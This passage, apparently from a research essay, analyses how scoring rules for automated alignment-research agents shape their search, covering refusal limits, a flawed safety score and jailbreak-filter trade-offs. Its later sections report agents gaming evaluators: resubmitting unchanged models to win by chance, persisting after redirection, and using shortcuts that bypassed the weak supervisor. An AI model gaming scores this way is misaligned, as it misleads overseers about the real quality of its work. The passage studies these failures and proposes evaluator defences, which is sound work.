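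On a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, the limit separated submissions whose refusal ratings were hard to tell apart. The winner scored 38.7 with a refusal rating of 1.015 (95% interval 1.004 to 1.030). A rejected submission scored 42.8 with a rating of 1.034 (1.011 to 1.061). The intervals overlap, so a second measurement might well have changed which one was allowed.

The safety score in these runs is also flawed, because a small improvement in one kind of safety can lower it. The score is the geometric mean over only the kinds of safety that improved, multiplied by the share that improved. If nine kinds close 40% of their headroom and the tenth doesn't improve, the score is 0.9 × 40 = 36%. If the tenth then closes 1% of its headroom, the score falls to about 28%. An agent would have to close about 14% of the tenth kind's headroom before working on it raised the score.

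Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Both figures are Petri scores, which the agent was optimising directly, and the paper doesn't compare the two versions' capability or refusals. The result is promising, but it doesn't show that the agent's training was nearly as good overall as the released model's.

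### Three scoring rules

The scoring rule determines where an agent searches. Suppose filter C's four settings are already on a leaderboard, and an agent can add one setting of filter A or B. One rule picks the setting with the lowest ASR among those with an FRR of at most 10%. Another adds the ASR to half the FRR, with lower totals better. A third scores a submission by the hypervolume it adds to the existing front, with the reference point at an FRR of 25% and an ASR of 60%.

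| Submission | ASR within the 10% limit | Weighted sum | Hypervolume added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of C so far | 17% | 20.5 | – |
| A at FRR 5% | 25% | 27.5 | 0 |
| A at FRR 10% | 15% | 20.0 | 25 |
| A at FRR 20% | Rejected | 18.0 | 40 |
| B at FRR 20% | Rejected | 22.0 | 20 |

When there is a limit, the agent submits A at 10%. Submissions will tend to cluster near the limit, where measurement error determines which ones pass.

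Under the weighted sum, the agent submits A at 20% FRR, and it would accept any FRR if the ASR fell enough. The choice of weights can also make the agent abandon a useful filter. With equal weights on FRR and ASR, C beats every setting of A, so the agent would drop A, even though A has the lowest ASR at both 10% and 20% FRR.

Added hypervolume also favours A at 20%, but A at 10% still earns 20 after that point is submitted, so the agent has a reason to fill in the rest of the curve. The credit depends on the order of submission, since B at 20% earns nothing if A at 20% is already on the front. It also depends on the reference point. Moving the reference FRR to 100% would raise the reward for A at 20% from 40 to 640. If a method scores too well by chance, that result stays on the front, and a better method that was measured accurately may then earn no credit.

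A limit is the best rule when the intended use is known, and added hypervolume is better for an open-ended search. The weighted sum makes sense only if the operator would trade one error for the other at a fixed rate.

### Keeping agents from exploiting the score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Their score, which had the same form as headroom closed, was the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance that their methods closed. The agents reached 0.97, while two human researchers reached 0.23 after spending a week on four existing methods.

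The agents' best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks but only 0.47 on new coding tasks. It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Some agents found shortcuts that produced right answers without the weak model's help, and Anthropic disqualified those entries. The full report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, concludes that automating this kind of research is already practical, but the production result is a good reason to limit that claim to small models and clearly defined scores.

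Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, and one of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard. Agents in other automated research runs have done the same with a judge whose scores varied randomly, and continued after researchers tried to redirect them to real work.

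Much of this no longer benefits the agent if the evaluator runs the sweep instead. The evaluator in Chen and colleagues' system already receives the trained parameters, so it could mix them with the original ones and record the headroom closed at several fixed capability losses. For methods that don't work well with mixing, the agent could name a strength setting in advance for the evaluator to vary.

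Final scoring also needs hidden data for the guardrail. Chen and colleagues used the same 700 capability questions for every method, so some winners may have passed partly by luck. Testing a few finalists on new questions would correct this, and the new set should be larger. At 70% accuracy, their rule would need about 3,600 questions per test to reject a measured drop of three points, which is too many for every attempt but manageable for the finalists.

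The evaluator should count every submission, including failures and repeats, and publish the total beside the best result. If an agent resubmits an identical model, the evaluator can return the stored score, so the agent gains nothing by trying again. Agents can get around this by making tiny changes to the model, so researchers should also retrain each finalist several times and report its average score on the hidden data.
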